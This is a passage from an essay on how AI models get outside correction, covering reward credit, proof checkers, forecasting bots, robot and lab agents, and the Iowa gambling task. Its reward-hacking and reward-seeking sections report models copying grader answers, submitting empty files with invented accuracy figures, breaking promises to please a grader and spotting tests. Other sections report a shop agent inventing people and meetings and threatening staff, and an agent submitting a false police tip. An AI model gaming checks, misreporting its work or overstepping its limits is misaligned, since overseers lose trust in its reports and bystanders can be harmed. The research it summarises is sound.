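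credit = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a credit of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The credits add up to zero, so an attempt gets positive credit only if it scores above the average of the model's attempts at the same problem.

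| Correct attempts out of eight | Credit for each correct attempt | Credit for each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to credit | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to credit |

A rare success gets more weight than a common one. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

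This supports Patel's view of imitation, at least where answers can be checked. A group of eight attempts is uninformative if they all fail. That happens in about 10% of groups when a model solves that kind of problem 25% of the time, and in 92% of groups when it solves them 1% of the time (0.99^8). A model that had learned nothing from text would write random tokens and practically never produce a proof, so there would be almost no successes to reward.

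The formula gives the same credit to every token in an attempt. If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, training reinforces both. A single reward therefore doesn't reveal which steps were good or bad, just as a fallen shelf doesn't reveal which belief was wrong. But over many problems, bad steps appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so on average training discourages them.

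### From school problems to open ones

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early success for this approach, wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion geometry program reached silver-medal standard on that year's Olympiad problems, which people had translated into Lean by hand.

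DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed that ordinary written reasoning could improve in a similar way. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. DeepSeek also trained a version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first giving the base model worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began to stop and reconsider its steps. Earlier models had mostly done this badly when asked to review their work without feedback.

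By late 2026, AI models were proving results that no person had proved. In October, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. In November they said they were satisfied, but that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary language.

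The proof builds on a programme the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s. So the model drew heavily on human work, and the checker let people trust an extension of that work that was too long for anyone to follow easily.

In November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large square grids grows with their size. When the side of each grid doubles, the textbook method takes 2³, or 8, times as many operations. With an exponent of 9/4, the best possible methods take about 2^2.25, or 4.8, times as many. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix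 Multiplication* that in October OpenAI had published methods whose exponents come as close as one likes to 9/4. The November paper gives an argument that no method can have a lower exponent.

The argument for the lower limit starts with a different task, checking whether a list contains any repeats. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many separate networks that do this task into a single network that is impossibly small. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that multiplying two n × n matrices therefore takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million. OpenAI's Lean code covers the theorem only for methods that never divide.

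This result bears on the warning about echo chambers. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have expected it too. According to Kasanmascheff, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove the exponent to be greater than 2. A model that began with human writing reached a conclusion that went against much of it, without anyone running a physical experiment.

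### Why a proof checker works

A proof checker meets the three conditions for a working corrective unusually well. Its verdict does not depend on what the prover believes or how elegant or confident the argument sounds, because a small program applies fixed rules of inference to each line. Its feedback is also specific. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports the line where the problem arose and often what remains to be proved there, which is far more than a carpenter learns from a collapsed shelf. The checker cannot make the reasoner revise, but training builds a tendency to do so, and an agent that receives the error message can try again immediately.

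The third premise of the argument about AI is that a text-trained model has no equivalent of the correction that people get from perception and action. This is false for mathematics, where a proof checker can correct the model even though the checker senses nothing outside the machine it runs on. Kant had already made an exception of mathematics. Defenders of the argument cannot easily dismiss this exception, because their first premise concerns long chains of reasoning, and few are as long as a million-line proof.

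Sutton replied to Patel that the consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. The distinction is sound, though it fits a little awkwardly with his earlier paper with Silver, which presents AlphaProof as an early example of learning from experience. A proof checker can confirm that two wall plugs rated at twenty kilograms each can together hold forty if they share the load equally, but not that the rating is right or that the plugs will share the load equally in an old plaster wall.

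Yang–Mills theory illustrates the difference. Physicists trusted it long before 2026 because its predictions match experiments very closely. The proof answered a separate question, whether the mathematics behind those predictions is consistent. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala contrasts this with quantum gravity. For Yang–Mills, the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. Finding a theory of quantum gravity requires choosing the right physical principles, which no checker can do.

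### What the certificate covers

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions someone has given it, which may not match what that person meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of whole numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 unless the programmer asks for numbers that can be negative. Someone who wanted to prove that a bank's software never lets an account go below zero could write the balance as this kind of whole number and get a valid proof, even though customers could still overdraw.

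A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with the accompanying Lean code. The code often placed stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change than the corresponding results in the paper did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code therefore supports the theorem, but a mathematician studying the paper can't rely on the code to confirm each step.

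People also have to decide whether a theorem is the one they wanted. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem explicitly rules out the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced, unless it comes with further results about the theory's properties. Running the code again would not settle this dispute, because it is about how to interpret a problem statement written in English.

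A proof checker also does not distinguish important results from routine lemmas. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the matrix paper contained an important result about how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect repeats in a list. The problem had been open since the early 1970s, but OpenAI had not announced the result, and the Lean code did not fully cover it.

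### Passing a test without doing the task

Program tests leave more room for error than proofs because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 100 randomly chosen tests 37% of the time. It will pass 500 tests less than 1% of the time, but only if the tests resemble the inputs that matter and the program's author is not trying to get around them.

Training can make a model try to do that. In the worked example, suppose that one of the six wrong attempts passes by cheating, perhaps by copying the expected outputs into the program. Three of the eight attempts now get a reward, and the cheat receives the same credit as each of the two honest solutions, +1.29. On a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly, the cheat could be the only attempt that passes, and its credit would be +2.65. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

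Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models realistic office and programming tasks that contained opportunities to cheat. In one task, the model had to search a large service log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. In another task, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the program file, and submitted an empty file along with invented figures. In its chain of thought, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

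R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of runs, the most of any model. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6%. Thaman calls the link between training method and cheating an association, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Simple precautions, such as keeping the grader's files where the model couldn't read them, cut cheating by almost 88% without lowering the success rate. But some models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, as one would expect from how training assigns credit.

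Cheating rates vary widely among more recent models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of these developers use reinforcement learning, so it evidently doesn't have to lead to high rates of cheating.

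Even the lowest of these rates can lead to frequent cheating. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 50 a day and cheated independently at each with a probability of 0.8%, it would cheat at least once on about one day in three. At 4.1%, it would do so on almost nine days in ten.

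### Learning what the grader wants

A model that copies answers from a file exploits a weakness in one test. The problem would be broader if training taught a model to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, whatever the task. Such a model would be hard to spot, because it would behave like an honest one whenever the grader rewarded the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate a model's concern for its grader from its concern for its users. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. If each copy then wrote in the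 style its grader supposedly preferred, the model cared more about the grader than about its users. The researchers trained the copies on these preferences instead of stating them in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker on the other two, and the researchers could not establish why.

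In a test of honesty, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
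|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the last column, the later version looks more honest. A developer who tested it only in that condition might conclude that training had improved its character, when training had mostly made it more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues also give examples in which newer models recognised such experiments as tests and chose the answer they thought would look good. Low cheating rates could be misleading for the same reason, although Gray Swan's figures don't show that they are.

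OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and developers can use further training to discourage this behaviour. But the finding does reveal a weakness in correction by reward, which may not correct what it doesn't check. Suppose an inspector checks a carpenter's shelves with a spirit level but never puts anything on them. The inspection doesn't depend on what the carpenter believes, and it will correct any shelf that slopes. A carpenter who wants sturdy shelves will still test whether the wall plugs hold, but one who wants only to pass has no reason to, and may get worse at this part of the job because nobody inspects it.

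Silver and Sutton's remedy is to let people adjust the reward when they see it producing something they don't want. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and change them when someone games the system, and they accept that it offers no guarantee. It also depends on people noticing the problem, so it still needs the human judgment they hoped to get beyond, now to correct the reward.

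### Ethics and philosophy

No program can test whether it is ever right to lie. In 1797 Kant argued that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Benjamin Constant had already called that kind of duty impossible to live by, and most philosophers since have sided with him. Both men had bodies and long experience of the world, but no observation could have shown either to be wrong. A model with no outside check on such a question is in the same position as the people who disagree about it.

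Computers can check parts of a philosophical argument. The logician Kurt Gödel left notes for a proof that God exists. In the 2010s, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo checked it by computer, and an automatic prover found that the assumptions in Gödel's notes contradict each other, a mistake readers had missed for decades. Dana Scott's slightly different version is consistent, and its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the check can't show whether those assumptions are true. Evidence can also refute the factual claims that many moral arguments rest on, such as the claim that a punishment deters crime.

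For the rest, developers mostly have to rely on human prejudgement. They can reward moral reasoning that raters approve of, but no later result shows whether the raters were right. If Silver and Sutton are correct about the ceiling, a model trained this way would have trouble improving on its raters' views. It could also learn to sound wise to them, much as o3 learned to side with its grader.

Their historical example works less well here than it does in physics. A model trained on European writing from 300 years ago would probably have defended slavery, but its lack of physical contact with the world would not have been the main reason. Slaveholders saw enslaved people suffer every day, and most still did not conclude that slavery was wrong. Many people in Britain who had never been near a plantation did change their minds, partly because they read accounts such as the one Olaudah Equiano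 published in 1789 of his own enslavement. Written testimony from someone they had not heard before helped correct their view.

A model can also receive that kind of correction, provided that the people who would object have been able to write and that it is not trained to discount them. Users who disagree with the model can also object to it directly. But if its reward comes from their approval, it may be rewarded as much for giving in to a bad objection as for accepting a good one.

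## Facts reached through search, robots and laboratories

A model with a search engine can usually look up the price of a wall plug or the result of an election, though not whether lying is ever right. Other facts aren't on record until somebody measures them, and an agent can help do that if it has a robot, a laboratory or people willing to follow its instructions.

### The agent's loop

An agent works in a cycle. The model writes a command, such as a search, a few lines of code or a movement for a robot. Ordinary software carries out the command and puts the result in the context window. The model then writes its next command based on everything in the window, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit.

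Suppose someone asks an agent for the average price in a German supplier's list, which has four entries: 2,49, 3,10, 4,01 and 1.250.

1. The model writes a program that reads each entry as a number and takes the average.
2. The program stops with the message "could not convert string to float: '2,49'".
3. The model had assumed that the list used decimal points. It now writes that the list uses decimal commas, and changes the program to replace each comma with a point.
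4. The program runs and prints 2.71.

The error message was a specific outside check because it named the entry that caused the trouble. But the answer is still wrong, because the program read 1.250 as one and a quarter, when in German notation it means one thousand two hundred and fifty. The true average is 314.90. No error message appeared this time because 1.25 is a valid number.

The correction about commas is also temporary, because it exists only as text in the context window. The agent may start with the same assumption when it later gets another list from the same supplier. It can save a note, or a person can add a line to its instructions, but either works only if the model reads the text and acts on it. Changing the model itself requires further training.

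### Forecasting from the news

Forecasts are a good test of whether models can reach new facts, because the outcome can't be in a model's training text if it hasn't happened yet. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that between May and August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

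Metaculus notes that the statistical tie in the spring tournament does not prove the teams are equal, because the results were compatible with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to a team worsened its results, and a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

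The bots could look up information beyond what they had learned in training. For the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) offered their makers free use of AskNews, a news search service. The winner of the spring tournament, GreeneiBot2, ran several news and web searches at once and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, an agent built by the firm Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that another firm, Mantic, gives its bot paywalled data.

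The bots did well by using other people's observations. For the question about Ethiopia, the bot relied on somebody there having counted the votes accurately and on the count being published. The professionals also rely mostly on reports, since few of them have probably been to the places they are asked about.

*Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with Preseen, concedes that models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience, but its writer now thinks this matters less than it once seemed. People often use judgment because proper research would take too long, whereas an agent can do a week's research in half an hour and look up how often similar events have happened. This is some evidence against Denning's emphasis on tacit knowledge, at least for questions with a long written record. Preseen has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the Forecasting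 Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reaches a similar one from a different set of questions.

The outcome of a forecast is an excellent outside check, but it comes weeks or months later and doesn't change the model that made the forecast, so the bot's makers have to learn from it. They can collect results more quickly than Tetlock's political experts, who might have needed decades to collect 400, because they can test the bot on past events. They give it a snapshot of the data from before an event, see what it would have predicted, change its instructions and run the same question again. A human forecaster can't forget the answer and try again. The method is only reliable if the model's training text ends before the event, since otherwise the bot's answer may come from that text.

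### An AI shopkeeper in a blue blazer

An agent that runs a business has to keep its facts consistent for weeks, while a forecasting bot can treat every question separately. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend* told the model that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also described it as "a digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs could restock and inspect the machine. Claudius, as the staff called the model, could search the web, change prices, message customers and email Andon Labs. It kept notes because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window.

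The shop lost money. Claudius offered tungsten cubes, which became a craze among the staff, without researching prices, and sometimes sold them below cost. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when almost all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, so the objection had no lasting effect on how it ran the shop.

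On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

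The episode ended when Claudius noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which the security team explained that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the model recovered.

A person who wrongly believes they are wearing a blazer can look down, but Claudius could not, so the third premise of the argument about AI describes its position well on this point. Still, its instructions called it a digital agent, and the people it worked with told it that its claims were impossible. This evidence was independent and specific, yet for a while the model did not revise its belief. When it did, it gave a false reason, a meeting it had invented. The invented meeting helped Claudius drop a belief,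 whereas Dorothy Martin's message about the light had helped her followers keep one after the facts refuted it.

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, describes a more successful shop run by newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes, but it's hard to be sure because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and the staff had begun to tire of haggling.

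Supervision by another agent was less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, much as copies of Claude Opus 4 had drifted into mysticism. Unlike the price Claudius had paid for a tungsten cube, Cash's approval depended on the model's tendency to please.

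People could still correct the agents easily, but could also mislead them easily. Both agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal. But during a vote on a name for the new boss, an employee claimed that everyone in his part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence, then announced that a member of staff called Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

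### How a robot model learns to move

Claudius needed people to fill the fridge, but a robot can move things itself. Many engineers now control robots with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind introduced one such model, RT-2, in 2023. To collect training data, operators steered robot arms by remote control through many thousands of simple tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer, while the robots recorded the images and movements. Each movement is a few numbers that give how far the hand shifts and turns in each direction and how far the gripper closes. RT-2 divides the range of each number into 256 steps, so a movement becomes a short row of tokens. If the hand can shift up to 10 cm either way, each step is about 0.8 mm.

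The engineers then took a model that had already learned from text and images and trained it to predict the operator's tokens from the picture and the instruction. They kept some web data in the mixture so the model would not lose its general knowledge. In use, the robot turns the predicted tokens back into a movement, takes another picture and repeats the process. In one demonstration, a robot told to pick up the extinct animal chose a toy dinosaur. Its knowledge that dinosaurs are extinct could only have come from the web.

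This training uses a real robot, but it corrects the model against what an operator did, much as text training corrects it against what an author wrote. Whether the can ended up in the drawer affects the training only indirectly, because engineers tend to keep recordings of successful attempts. So Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that robot training connects a model's movements with their success is truer of some robot models than others.

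Recordings of skilled operators also contain few mistakes, so a model that learns from them sees few repairs. Suppose a robot has a chance e of straying from the operator's path at each step, and never finds its way back. An early mistake then spoils every later step, and in a task of T steps the expected number of steps off course is roughly

e × T²/2

as long as e × T is small. With e at 1% and T at 20, this comes to 2 steps. A robot that always recovered at the next step would spend only e × T, or 0.2 steps, off course. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell showed in 2011 how to get closer to the better figure. The robot attempts the task itself, and an expert shows what to do in the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.

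Some companies now train robot models on the results of the robots' own actions. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a model that learned from demonstrations, from operators who took over when it went wrong, and from its own attempts, scored by how well they turned out. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the extra training more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and cut failures by about half.

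### GPT-5.1 and the penguin

Spinelli and Martins had GPT-5.1, which had no such training, steer a wheeled robot towards a toy penguin in the study that showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of internal models. It chose whether the robot should advance, reverse or turn, and how far. It tended to drive forward while the penguin was still off to one side, turn a little and drive forward again, so the robot approached in a spiral. A person would probably have turned to face the penguin first.

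In a harder task, the model had to knock the penguin over. In one run, the robot drove into the toy and stopped so close against its side that the camera couldn't show whether it had fallen. The model had the robot reverse 14 cm to get a better view. The next picture showed the penguin still standing, so the robot hit it and backed away again, and this time the penguin was lying down. Only two of the five attempts fully succeeded. In one of the others, the robot reached the penguin but failed to knock it over, and in the remaining two it never found the penguin.

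Ten attempts by one model can't show how reliable it is. But when a picture didn't answer a question, the model moved the robot to take one that would, which is the advantage of acting over watching. It did this without having trained on a robot. It couldn't feel the table leg that stopped the robot in the earlier task, though a switch on the bumper might have let it detect the contact.

None of this shows that controlling a robot makes a model better at reasoning about other things. There is much stronger evidence that what a model learns elsewhere helps it control a robot, as with the dinosaur. In one of the few relevant tests, Google's PaLM-E project in 2023, researchers trained language models of three sizes on a mixture of images, text and robot data, then measured how well they still did ordinary language tasks. On tasks that required a written answer, the smallest model lost 87% of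 its earlier performance and the largest lost about 4%. Less than a tenth of the mixture came from robots, so the experiment can't show what far more robot experience would do, but it counts against the idea that a little physical experience improves reasoning in general.

### A laboratory that tests its own recipes

Robots can also be the first to test a prediction about matter. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders with little human help. It tries to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. A program trained on published recipes proposes ingredients and a temperature, robot arms mix and heat the powders, and an X-ray machine measures the product. If too little of the sample is the target compound, another program uses the result to choose a different recipe.

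Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in November 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. Only 37% of the 355 recipes the lab tried produced their target. For six of the compounds it eventually made, the first recipes had yielded nothing.

One target was a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. X-ray measurements showed that the first recipe worked poorly and that its ingredients had formed two other compounds instead. Converting those into the target would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, which left little energy to drive the reaction further. The program then chose a route through a different intermediate compound that left 77 thousandths to release, and the yield rose by about 70%.

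The same laboratory also shows how a real measurement can leave a mistake uncorrected. In 2024, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others re-examined the X-ray results and argued that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The calculations had assumed that each kind of metal atom occupies its own place in the crystal, but different metals often mix at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. A-Lab's software had compared the X-ray patterns with the predicted ordered crystals and found a good enough match. It had used the predictions to interpret measurements that were independent of them, and people who knew about disorder had to find the error.

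### What the databases left out

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that began without any new measurement. Its researchers asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside one enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

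The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, which comes from a virus that infects bacteria, but its connection with the repeats and a neighbouring gene seemed new.

The agents found the pattern in less than a day from information already in the databases, but that information was not enough to establish what the system does. A DNA database records the order of the letters, and although a resemblance to CRISPR suggests that the repeats might help to recognise something, many things in biology look alike and work differently. Finding the function required laboratory experiments, and Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that human scientists do all the physical work. Their first experiments showed that cells copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs, so the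 repeats are probably not just inert DNA. But Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which the company last updated on 7 October, two weeks after the announcement, still gives the function as unknown.

### How long a patient takes to answer

Experiments on people take much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that acts on it. By early 2021, about a year and a half after starting, the company had chosen the molecule, now called rentosertib. It then had to test whether the drug was safe and effective.

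The results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 for those on a placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the disease develops over years. In September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require before approval.

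By then, about seven years had passed since the project began, and AI had shortened mainly the part before anyone took the drug. A better model might choose a more promising molecule or predict side effects that would otherwise end a trial, but researchers would still have to wait to see how patients' lungs scar. That wait limits how much a model can learn from trials. A program test that takes a minute can run half a million times in a year, so a model that trains on the results can make many mistakes and still improve. A drug company that waits several years for each trial result has to get most of its corrections from other sources, such as experiments on cells and animals and the records of earlier trials, which can't settle whether the drug helps patients.

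### The false police tip

Even when an action has an immediate result, the agent may receive only the uninformative part of it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although it had seen nobody. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

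To an agent told to complete a form, an accepted submission looks like success. The web form checks only whether the required boxes are filled in, not whether the sender saw anyone in the street, so no feedback could have shown the agent that the tip was false. The same problem arose with the price list, where the program ran without errors but printed the wrong average. The false tip, however, could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

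The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This was a correction in a sense, but neither the model nor Anthropic heard about it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had known nothing about the tip, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

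Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a further check to future ones. It had found other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on websites, often by working around a restriction when it could not complete a task. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. Later models may learn something from July's mistakes, but only because people found them by reviewing the records.

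## Whether bodily feelings act as a brake, and whether AI needs one

Claude Haiku 4.5 entered an invented sighting in the Philadelphia police form much as it would have completed any other form. Most people would feel uneasy about sending detectives a made-up sighting, and the feeling might stop them. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that good judgment depends on feelings like this. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, when a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of situation with the body's reaction, such as a tight stomach. When a similar choice comes up, the reaction returns and steers the person away, often before they can explain why.

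A somatic marker is the best candidate for a bodily signal that corrects people because, unlike hunger or tiredness, it would relate to a particular choice.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. Players pick 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also lose some. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes how the decks differ, and the table shows the result of drawing ten cards from each.

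| Deck | Win on each card | Losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Players know none of this at the start, and the bad decks look better because they pay twice as much. If the one loss in deck B is equally likely to be any of the ten cards, a player who has turned over five has a 50% chance of having seen only wins.

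Bechara's team also measured how much players' skin sweated before each choice. According to *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013), the team reported that healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks between the 10th and the 50th card. On average, they had no hunch that those decks were riskier until about the 50th card, and couldn't explain why until about the 80th. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down at the front of the brain, didn't sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and they preferred those decks. Some worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

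The evidence that the body reacted first was weak, because the difference in sweating was never statistically significant. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland also challenged the claim that players didn't know what they were doing. Bechara's team had asked open questions, such as how players felt about the game. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains that Maia and McClelland instead had players rate each deck and estimate its average result. Before the point at which Bechara's team had reported a difference in sweating, these players already knew enough to choose well. But Maia and McClelland didn't measure sweating, so their players' bodies could still have reacted even earlier.

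Fernie and Tunney measured both knowledge and sweating in 32 people, mostly postgraduate students. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and up to that point they sweated no differently before choosing from good decks than from bad ones. Players who showed this knowledge had already reacted more strongly to losses from the bad decks. Other laboratories have found an early difference in sweating before choices, so the question remains unsettled.

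The patients' poor choices have another explanation. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the large losses came early, and patients with the same kind of brain damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have had trouble giving up a preference rather than sensing a warning.

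A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive less feedback from the body. In 2001 Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the task to people with spinal cord injuries at the neck, who did about as well as anyone else. Damasio's theory can accommodate this result, because such injuries leave some routes from the body to the brain open, and because the theory never required a real bodily reaction every time. *Unconscious knowledge* describes his "as-if body loop", in which the brain recreates the effect of a bodily reaction without involving the body. But if that loop is enough to guide a choice, a working body is not essential at the moment of choosing.

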